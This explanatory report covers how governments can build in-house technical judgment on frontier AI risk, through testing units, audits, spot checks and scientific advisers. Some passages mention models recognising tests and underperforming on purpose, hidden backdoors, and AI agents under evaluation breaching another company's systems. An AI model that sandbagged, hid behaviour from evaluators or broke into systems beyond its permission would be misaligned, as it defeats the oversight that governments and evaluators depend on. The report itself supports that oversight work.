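# How governments can build in-house technical judgment on frontier AI risk

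## What technical judgment on frontier AI means and who supplies it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and analysing data. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems. Governments everywhere have to decide whether to restrict them, buy them, warn people about them or leave them alone.

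Technical judgment on frontier AI is a reasoned view, with stated confidence, of what a system can do, how it may fail and how much to trust the evidence. Governments need this judgment to make good policy decisions, but it does not determine those decisions. It is in-house when the people who supply it work for the state and answer to it, unlike consultants or company staff whom officials call in case by case. An in-house team can still use outside tests and experts, but the government needs someone on the public payroll who can tell a good test from a bad one and say so to a minister.

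### Evidence, judgment and decision

Suppose a company announces that its new model finds serious flaws in widely used software. The minister responsible has to know whether that is true, how much it matters and what the government could do about it.

The evidence here is the company's test results, the flaws it has reported to the software's makers, and any tests the government's own staff ran, but none of this answers the minister's question. A technical judgment, in invented wording, might be that the model very probably finds exploitable flaws without expert help, that how often it does so is less certain because the company chose which programs to report on, and that attackers who cannot get this model will probably have something similar within the year. Each of these statements goes beyond the data, carries a level of confidence, and could later turn out to be noticeably wrong.

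The last statement shows how evidence leads to a judgment. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government's testing body, compared models that anyone can download with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On cyber tasks, two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The judgment drawn from this evidence is that if a company holds back a closed model, it will probably be around half a year before others can download a comparable one, and that this delay is getting shorter. A good adviser would also tell the minister that the judgment rests on two models and assumes the pattern will continue.

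Deciding how to respond is a separate step. The minister could ask the company to delay the release, arrange early access for the people who maintain the software, warn the banks, or do nothing. To choose, the minister has to weigh the drawbacks of delay, the risk to the public, and relations with the country where the company is based, none of which any test measures. An adviser can estimate how many flaws maintainers could fix during a three-month delay, but the minister has to decide whether the delay is worth it.

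The United States faced a real version of this case in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the White House hastily set up a task force across agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives into an impromptu meeting. Yet weeks after Mythos was released, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to it, even though that agency was one of the bodies that most needed to form its own judgment.

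Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do, then released it to the public on 9 July. Earlier, the government had directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns about their cyber capabilities.

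### Why governments start behind

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, reports that the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 such models that year, institutions in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. A government outside those two countries will therefore usually have no frontier developer on its territory. Even in the United States, private firms make most of the choices about training data, safeguards and release.

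Companies also hold most of the data about how their models behave. The panel notes that developers design most of the safety tests for their own models and that, although the law requires some disclosures, government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It says assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". IFP describes the same gap in Washington, where competition keeps much of the important knowledge secret and briefings to policymakers tend to be infrequent and sanitized. IFP was arguing for a bigger budget for the US testing centre, so it had a reason to present the gap as large, but the UN panel had no such budget to defend and came to much the same view.

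Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change in AI, according to the UN panel. The panel cites a 2024 journal article, which may miss the few countries that have hired since, but nothing suggests that most governments now have the staff they need.

Rapid progress in AI makes all of this matter more. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, cited AISI tests in which the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of about 2.3 in six months and 5.3 in a year. On this measure, an assessment that was accurate a year ago would understate the length of tasks today's models can complete by a factor of about five.

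It is tempting to conclude that governments mainly need disclosure, and that a law forcing companies to hand over their files would close the gap. It would help, but probably not enough, because the files are hard to read correctly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists several reasons:

- A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training, in which case a high score says little about similar questions.
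- Models now score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, which then cannot separate a very capable model from a better one.
- A model may recognise that it is under test and perform worse on purpose, or behave better than it would in use.
- Methods for testing agents, which act over long periods with tools, are still immature.

Interpreting a company's results properly takes someone who knows all this and does not work for the company. The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. More data does not remove this dilemma, so governments need people who can estimate how likely a risk is before anyone has proved it.

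An AI company knows its model, but it generally does not know which vulnerable system a hostile state is already probing, or how hard a particular pathogen is to make in practice. Governments can draw on intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and classified data for this. The US testing centre, CAISSI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies on its evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Governments are therefore at a much greater disadvantage in judging what a model can do than in judging what would follow if it did it.

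### Four forms the capacity can take

An embedded adviser is a scientist placed inside government with direct access to a minister or head of government. This makes advice faster, because a minister who must answer by the evening can ask one person who understands both the test results and the decision. In the UK, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer in mid-2026. In September the government made Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). But an adviser without a team cannot test a model and will mostly be interpreting other people's evidence.

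An advisory committee is a group of mostly outside experts who advise government part-time. It brings in people the government could never hire full-time, and who can tell officials they are wrong without risking their careers. Its weakness is that frontier AI can change a lot between meetings. If a committee meets every six months, the length of cyber task that models can complete may more than double from one meeting to the next.

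A standing technical unit is a permanent government body whose own staff test systems and analyse risk. Of the four forms, it is the only one that routinely produces new evidence, and this evidence does not come from the developer. It is also well placed to notice changes between models, because the staff who test a new model ran the same tests on the previous one.

An emergency advice group consists of experts whom a government convenes when a crisis begins and stands down when it ends. The best-known example is the UK's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers through the Covid-19 pandemic. Such a group can quickly bring experts from many disciplines together on one urgent question, which is useful when a crisis doesn't fit within any existing body's remit. The White House task force of spring 2026 was also a crisis body, but IFP describes it as an interagency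 group, which coordinates officials and doesn't necessarily provide scientific advice.

A state can use several of these at once. By its own description from mid-2026, the AI Security Institute combines a standing unit of more than a hundred technical staff, an adviser to the prime minister among its leaders, and an advisory board of national security and machine learning specialists. This arrangement puts the person who briefs the prime minister close to the people who run the tests. But unless the board is active, an error inside the unit can reach the prime minister without review by anyone outside it.

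### Independent of whom?

"Independent" advice on frontier AI involves two qualities, though people often speak of them as one. A body can easily have one without the other.

Independence from companies means that a developer cannot determine what the body sees, tests or concludes. Public salaries alone do not secure this. AISI tests models before release in collaboration with the companies, and says that this work lets it support their safety decisions. CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and NIST describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government for testing. Such bodies can reach conclusions that a company dislikes, but the company could in principle stop cooperating. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act from within the European Commission, has legal powers behind it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict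 their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers make access less dependent on goodwill, but they do not supply the expertise to use it well.

Independence from ministers means that politicians can choose the questions and make the decisions but cannot change the findings. This is difficult for an in-house body because its staff work for the government, and their findings may reflect badly on its policies. CAISI's tasks include both technical evaluations and a policy aim, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In the UK, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are joint issuers of the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release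 on new government measures. This is not improper, but it may make it harder for outsiders to separate the institute's findings from the government's programme. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

Experts can be too far removed from politics to be useful to governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that fit political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI leans towards independence. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the panel's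 *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The drawback is that the panel is not any government's in-house adviser, so a minister who has to make a decision within days cannot turn to it for advice.

### Who supplies judgment in late 2026

Names in this field change often enough to cause confusion. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) says some agencies still do not follow the order. The term usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in CAISSI's name it means AI.

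AISI's new directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, whose *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) appeared on 30 November. AISI's parent department is less clear. Its website still names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but an October government speech, Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), appeared under a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

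The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Mätzler represents model providers and found the office's approach before August very cooperative.

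The two international bodies assess evidence for all governments. Independent experts write the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July and its first thematic brief in September. The brief covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027.

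These five sources overlap. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian machine learning researcher, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and was on AISI's advisory board in mid-2026. A government should not count agreement among these three as three separate confirmations.

| Body | What it is | What it supplies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | UK standing technical unit | Its own tests of models before and after release; research on risks and remedies | Active; access by agreement with companies |
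| CAISSI | US testing centre within NIST | Unclassified tests for national security risks; assessments of US and foreign systems | Active under its third name; agreements with companies are voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Regulator within the European Commission | Scrutiny of general-purpose models under the AI Act | Enforcing since 2 August 2026 |
| International AI Safety Report | Review by independent experts | A shared summary of the science for policymakers | Second full edition published 3 February 2026 |
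| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | Annual reports and thematic briefs, without policy prescriptions; no military AI | First brief published 21 September 2026 |

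## Deciding which questions the government must answer itself

Even the UK and the US, which have dedicated testing centres, cannot answer every technical question about frontier AI with their own staff. A government that wants in-house judgment therefore has to start by deciding how to answer each question. It can produce an answer with its own staff, or buy one from an auditor, a firm that checks a company's claims or controls for a fee. It can also borrow one from an ally, a university or an international panel, usually for free and with little say over what the work covers.

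Most answers combine government and outside work. A contractor might use a university's method to write a test that officials then run on a government machine.

### Four tests for sorting questions

- Does the supplier have a stake in the answer? A developer usually gains if the answer is that its model is ready for release. An auditor who hopes for another contract from that developer has a weaker version of the same stake.
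- Could the state spot a wrong answer? Someone on the public payroll would have to be able to repeat the work, or at least see where it went wrong.
- How fast does the minister need it? Buying a new study means writing a specification, running a tender and waiting, which can easily take months. A team that tested the previous model can often say something useful within days.
- Does the answer depend on secrets? These may be the state's own, such as intelligence about an attacker, or the company's, such as the inner workings of an unreleased model.

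When a government decides whether to outsource a question, the most important consideration is probably whether it could spot a wrong answer. Governments buy bridges from builders who want to pass inspection, and this mostly works because the inspector knows what a bad weld looks like. Outsourcing is dangerous when the supplier has a stake in the answer and the government can't check it. Questions like that should stay in-house even when this is slow and expensive.

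### Applying the tests to five questions

| Question | Developer's stake | Could the state spot a wrong answer? | Speed and secrecy | Where to get the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | High | Usually, by re-running tests | Days to weeks; some tests need classified data | Make for security risks, buy for general abilities |
| Do its safeguards hold? | High | Easily if the answer is "no", hardly if it is "yes" | Days to weeks; attack methods are sensitive | Buy the attacks, judge the results in-house |
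| Can its behaviour be trusted? | High | Rarely, with current methods | Slower; may need the model's internals | Borrow methods, judge the results in-house |
| What will models do next year? | High, in both directions | Only afterwards | Months; companies know their unreleased models | Borrow forecasts, keep score in-house |
| What would a policy change? | High | Rarely | Often days; plans are confidential | Make, with borrowed economics |

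The question of what a model can do is the easiest to split between organisations. IFP's costing of the US testing centre, then called CAISI, assigns few staff to general capability tests because industry already does these well, though IFP thinks the centre should still run and review some. It expects the centre to share chemical, biological and nuclear tests with departments that have the expertise, such as Energy and Homeland Security. Contracts and grants would add only about 10% to the cost of staff and overheads, so most of the work would stay inside government even with this sharing.

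Governments can safely hire contractors to attack AI safeguards, ideally using several teams. When a contractor gets around a safeguard, it can hand over the method for officials to try the same day. But a failed attack shows only that one team couldn't get around the safeguard in the time it had, so the government needs its own staff to judge how much confidence that result justifies.

It is much harder to judge whether a model's behaviour can be trusted, for example whether it will pursue aims that its users did not give it. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and there is no settled method for ruling out hidden behaviour. IFP treats the search for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger switches on) as an open research problem and expects people outside government to do much of the work. Borrowing outside expertise makes sense here because academics will publish their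 methods and other academics will look for flaws in them. It does not make sense to buy a certificate from an auditor, because neither the auditor nor the customer would know if it was wrong.

Companies have an advantage in forecasting next year's models because they have already seen some of them. They also have incentives to skew their forecasts in either direction, since a high forecast helps to raise money and a low one may help to put off regulation. But wrong forecasts eventually become apparent, so one or two analysts could collect forecasts from companies, academics and professional forecasters, record them with dates, and score them. After a few rounds, the government would have some idea whom to believe.

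Predicting a policy's effect takes technical judgment, even though it may not look like a technical question. For example, judging the value of delaying a model's release requires knowing how quickly rivals will catch up, how quickly maintainers will fix flaws, what the intelligence services know about likely attackers, and what else the government plans to do. No outsider knows all of this, and most people who know the industry well enough to guess have something to gain or lose from the answer. A unit that only tests models won't answer the question either, so someone in government has to be responsible for it.

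### Two states that lost the ability to check

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and for decades it has let manufacturers' employees do part of that work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this arrangement, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 people. The arrangement had a reasonable case behind it, because Boeing knew its aircraft best, the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do everything, and flying had become much safer over the same decades.

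Boeing gave the new aircraft software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on the reading of a single sensor, and Boeing made it considerably more powerful during development. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. An international review convened by the FAA concluded in 2019 that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in certifying it, to assess it independently. In 2020 the House transportation committee reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this test and did not tell the agency.

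Boeing stood to lose a lot of money if pilots turned out to need simulator training, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft in that case. The FAA could accept such a conflict of interest as long as its own engineers could tell a bad safety analysis from a good one. But they had hardly seen the analysis of MCAS, so the agency had given up its best chance of catching the flaw, although full public certification might have missed it too. Investigators also found failures in design, maintenance and pilot training.

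Public Health England (PHE), which ran disease surveillance and public laboratories from 2013 to 2021, lost capacity in a different way. Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, told the Covid-19 inquiry that PHE's research had been outsourced before the pandemic. When the virus arrived, PHE quickly developed a test but could not operate at scale. According to the 18 February 2020 minutes of SAGE, the UK's emergency advice group, PHE could cope with five new cases a week, and perhaps fifty if it expanded.

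Borrowing did work for some things. More than 350 scientists, most of them unpaid, contributed to SAGE during the pandemic, according to the inquiry's report, *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025). They could model an epidemic from their universities, but they could not bring laboratories, data systems and trained operators with them. Vallance also told the inquiry that a crisis structure needs people inside government who understand enough science to absorb the evidence. It is hard to say how much outsourcing research contributed to the shortage of testing and tracing, since PHE might still have had too few laboratories even with all its researchers in-house. The AI equivalent of the laboratory is a working test set-up with secure machines and staff who have used it before, and a government would struggle to borrow that in the week it is needed.

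### Which evaluations public bodies should run

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to divide this work between government and the private sector. It compares nine existing auditing regimes, which cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity in nuclear power, electricity grids and government contracting. It scores each regime on how severe and uncertain the risks were, how hard the auditor had to work to verify a claim, how sensitive the information was and how concentrated the market was.

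Public bodies did more of the auditing where these scores were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Where a mistake did less harm and there were many firms or products to check, as with radio devices and annual accounts, private parties did most of it. Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical, given the risk, the uncertainty, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. An auditor whom the company picks is acceptable only when people understand the risks well and the tests are standard.
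2. Ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits with little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, the division of work between government and private auditors depends mostly on how deeply a test examines the model. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, a white-box test examines its internal workings, and a gray-box test falls between the two. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in gray- and white-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private auditors could take on governance audits (whether a company has sound procedures for managing risk and follows them), most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. The state would accredit these auditors and penalise bad work.

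Depth of access is a slightly rough guide to which questions the government must answer itself. Anyone could ask a model about a pathogen through its public interface, but grading the answers might take classified knowledge. Under the four tests, the government would keep that evaluation in-house even though it needs only black-box access.

Stein and colleagues conclude that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU may need hundreds of full-time staff. They scaled the staffing of public bodies in their case studies to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and assumed that some audits would need up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat. A large share of the staff would have to be technical specialists. Such specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products directly.

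This is a first, simplistic estimate, as they acknowledge. The industry has grown a lot since 2024, but the number of audits need not grow with revenue. IFP's figures allow a rough check. IFP estimates that a fully equipped US testing centre would cost $84 million a year, compared with a current budget of about $15 million, and puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. If the whole $84 million went on staff, it would pay for 240 people. The $52 million for the four main areas of work would pay for about 150. Two quite different methods therefore give answers in the low hundreds, which is mildly reassuring, although IFP wants a bigger budget for the centre and based its figures partly on existing institutes. The White House's 2027 request of $27 million would pay for fewer than 80 people at the same rate.

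A bigger weakness is that the study describes who does the auditing in each industry but doesn't measure whether the auditing works. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime whose auditors suit its risks will be effective, but a state can be formally responsible for an audit without understanding what it is approving. Aviation is an awkward example for them because it ranks among the industries with the most public involvement and also produced the 737 MAX.

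In several of the nine industries, including aviation, public bodies learned enough from continued access to write standard procedures, and private auditors then took over more of the work. This suggests that the state should do more in-house at first than it expects to do in the long run. It also suggests that the state should have a right to see auditors' working papers, because audit firms may have no reason to share what they learn from inside access.

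### The case for private auditors, and the White House Accord

Private auditors can hire quickly, pay market salaries and spread the cost of rare skills over several clients. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, adds that the profession has decades of experience setting standards for competence and independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and neither group can automatically assess every part of an AI system. Schellman sells AI audits, so Desai has a stake here, but the point about skills seems right. It applies equally to a government unit staffed only by machine learning engineers.

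Speed is a less clear advantage than it seems. Desai welcomes a new service, from the US accountants' professional body and a partner, that retests AI agents every quarter. AISI measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete as doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow by about half between quarterly tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Public testers also have this problem.

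The largest trial of private auditing is just starting. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

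- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to deadlines in December. Each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have the standards to be audited against, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

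Desai's main complaint is that the Accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, supplies some of the missing detail. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose their methods and the access they had, and take no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls on each company to host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree.

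Better standards would not solve a more basic problem for governments. Under the Accord, the company hires the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which is worth knowing, but a minister may need to know whether the model would help someone attack a particular electricity grid. Washington might get to read the company's audit, but it would set the question and own the answer only if it bought an audit itself.

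Industry may also write the standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the task force may permit companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry body to test models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Such a body could relieve public staff of a lot of routine testing, but it would also make it more important that some of them can tell whether the tests are any good.

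### Can a state check companies it cannot match?

Governments can do useful in-house testing without matching the labs in talent, computing power or knowledge of the labs' models, because checking a claim takes far fewer resources than producing it, and a state does not have to check every claim. Critics often call such testing a waste of money because governments will never close that gap, and they are mostly right about the gap.

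Suppose a company publishes test results with a new model, and five of its claims are false. The government re-runs the tests behind a random 20% of the claims. Each false claim has an 80% chance of going unchecked, so the chance of missing all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The government therefore has about a 67% chance of catching at least one.

This calculation assumes that each claim has an independent 20% chance of selection, that the company does not know which claims the government will pick, that a re-run always exposes a false claim, and that the government has enough access to repeat the test, which depends on its terms with the company. Independence matters least of these, since the figure would be 69% if the government picked exactly 10 claims out of 50.

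| Change to the example | Chance of catching at least one false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Only one claim is false | 20% |
| A re-run exposes a false claim only half the time | 41% |
| All five errors sit in one test suite, and the state samples one suite in five | 20% |
| The state re-runs 37% of claims instead of 20% | 90% |

A single false claim will therefore probably go undetected, but a company that keeps making false claims is more likely to be caught. If each of four releases contains one false claim, the government has a 59% chance of catching at least one. That risk may worry a company that cares about its reputation, and one confirmed failure gives the government a reason to re-run everything else.

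Honestly reported results can also fail to reproduce, because models give different answers on different runs and small changes in the set-up affect scores. If each re-run of a true claim had a 5% chance of failing, ten re-runs would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Spot checks therefore still need good engineers who can tell a false alarm from a false claim, though far fewer than a lab employs.

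The objection is still partly right. Spot checks cover only what a company chooses to claim, so they will miss a dangerous ability that the company never tested for. They also do little to show whether a model's behaviour can be trusted, because repeating a poor test gives the same poor answer. And the labs will keep their head start on next year's models however much the state spends.

### What small states can do

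A country of five million people will not hire hundreds of evaluators, but it can divide the work with other countries. Suppose five small states each re-test 4% of a company's claims, and five of the claims are false. Each state alone has about an 18% chance of catching at least one false claim. If the states choose samples that don't overlap and share the results, they cover 20% of the claims and the chance rises to 67%.

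Governments already do some testing jointly. In November 2024, nine countries, including Kenya, Singapore, the UK and the US, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with the European Commission. That month, the US, UK and Singapore institutes ran a first joint test on Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. A later exercise in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, found that safeguards held better in some than in others.

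A small state can offer knowledge of its languages in return, for example. Large institutes have plenty of engineers but few people who can judge whether an answer in Telugu is harmful. They also have few people who understand local banking systems or an unusual electricity grid. Downloadable models are the easiest to start with, because no company has to agree to the test. EU members can also work through the EU AI Office, which can evaluate models for all of them.

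A government should apply the same four tests to answers from allies as to answers it buys, since allies can also have a stake in the result. The US centre's job includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so a small state should not treat its view of an American model as impartial. An ally may also withhold classified results, which are likely to include the most worrying ones.

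Even a very small state will need a few people of its own. They would read the large institutes' results, take part in the joint tests and recheck a handful of claims that matter locally. They would also work out how a policy would affect their own country, because no foreign institute is likely to do that.

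## Placing a scientific adviser beside the decision-maker

A government that can check a company's claims still has to get the results to the decision-maker in time and in words that person can use. Usually somebody writes a report, but the writer has to guess what the minister will want to know and is not in the room to correct a misreading. An embedded adviser can answer the minister's questions directly and come back an hour later with a correction.

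Much of a scientific adviser's work is translating technical findings for the decision-maker, and the hard part is keeping the uncertainty in. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But in a prepared quote in the Prime Minister's Office's news story from the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", without mentioning the institute's uncertainty. An adviser who saw the draft could have included it.

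A minister who hears "highly uncertain" will probably ask whether that means one chance in ten or one in two, and what evidence would settle it. An adviser can answer on the spot or find someone who can. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and asked what they saw in their own research and what governments should do. Such calls are useful, but the prime minister then needs someone to say which answers AISI has been able to check.

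An adviser can also catch a badly framed choice before officials spend a week writing it up. Suppose officials ask a minister to either block a model or allow it. If comparable downloadable models will follow in about six months, a block mostly delays the risk, and the minister should be asking what needs to be fixed in that time and who will fix it. Experts commissioned to compare blocking with allowing will probably make that comparison without raising this question.

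### The bombing estimate of 1942

Winston Churchill needed someone to explain science to him more than most leaders did. He had a very shaky grasp of the subject and twice failed the entrance exam for the Sandhurst military academy because of his mathematics, according to The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*. Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, explained it to him. Lindemann was a physicist and friend who ran the prime minister's statistical section.

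On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill an estimate of what bombing could do to Germany. Each new bomber would drop about 40 tons of bombs in its lifetime. Raids on British cities suggested that each ton dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. Britain would build about 10,000 heavy bombers by mid-1943, and Lindemann assumed that half of their bombs would hit built-up areas. That was enough to make most of the 22 million people in Germany's 58 largest towns homeless, which Lindemann thought would break their spirit.

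Henry Tizard, a leading scientist at the Air Ministry, wrote to Lindemann on 15 April to question the inputs. Tizard expected 7,000 bombers, and thought it unlikely that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. With Lindemann's other figures unchanged, those two corrections cut the result by about two-thirds:

| | Lindemann | Tizard's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers built by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
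| Share of bombs on target | 50% | 25% at most |
| Tons on target | 200,000 | 70,000 at most |
| People made homeless | 20–40 million | 7–14 million at most |

Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate was five times too high. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who worked for the navy, independently said six times. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* reports that a post-war survey of the destruction found it was ten times too high, so both critics had underestimated the error.

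The claim about morale was weak too. Lindemann had written that Hull showed signs of strain after the raids. Nine days later, the scientists who had studied Hull and Birmingham reported some anxiety, but no mass anti-social behaviour and no measurable effect on health. When Tizard objected to the figures, Lindemann replied that they were for the prime minister's benefit, not for statistical analysis, and that the effects would be catastrophic anyway.

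C. P. Snow, a novelist who had worked as a scientist, made the quarrel between Lindemann and Tizard famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960. He concluded that a single scientist with the leader's ear is dangerous when no other scientist is close enough to contradict them. Wilkie draws much the same lesson, noting that others could check Lindemann's sums but none had his political weight, and that Tizard's opponents called him a defeatist.

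Later writers have corrected this story in several ways. Langworth points out in *Frederick Lindemann* that Lindemann was not Churchill's only scientific adviser and had personally brought several of the critics to Churchill's attention. In 1941 Lindemann had also initiated the study that embarrassed the air force by showing that only about a third of attacking aircraft got within five miles of their target. The order to bomb German cities went out six weeks before the estimate, so Lindemann was strengthening the case for an existing policy. Snow recalled that everyone agreed the offensive was not worth concentrating on if the critics were right, but this is harder to accept because he and Blackett had both been on the losing side of the debate.

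A narrower version of Snow's lesson still holds after these corrections. The objections did reach the government, and the Cabinet asked for a second opinion, but from a High Court judge, John Singleton. He doubted that Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing if Russia held out. Churchill lacked a second scientist of equal standing who could redo the calculations and explain the difference. Even that might not have changed the policy, since the air force had its own reasons for wanting it.

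### Chief scientific advisers

Britain created the post of chief scientific adviser to the whole government in 1964. The first holder was Solly Zuckerman, one of the two scientists who had led the Hull and Birmingham study.

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser ranks with the most senior civil servants, advises the prime minister and Cabinet, and reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. The adviser has an office, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). Most departments also have a chief scientific adviser, who advises inside the department and works with the others across government. A prime minister can therefore hear from a scientist who doesn't work for the department responsible for the policy.

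Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the Covid-19 inquiry that the job was mainly to give policymakers science advice, and much less to advise on policy for science. The two are easy to confuse, and an AI adviser who spends the week on research grants and data centres will have little time to explain a test result.

A permanent adviser can also start work before a minister knows that advice is needed. Vallance had a team monitoring the outbreak in Wuhan by 3 January 2020, according to GO-Science's *Opening statement on behalf of the Government Office of Science*, and called a first precautionary meeting of SAGE on 22 January.

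### How advisers' roles worked in the pandemic

Vallance worked closely with Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England and the government's principal medical adviser. The two spoke several times a day and agreed in the vast majority of cases. They told the inquiry that when they disagreed, they could explain why to decision-makers. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said that they presented the science in the way most useful to politicians. This account comes mostly from the participants themselves, and Hallett, the inquiry's chair, accepted it. Still, two advisers who jointly chair the same expert group will tend to share its mistakes, so the pair was a weaker check than two separate sources of advice would have been.

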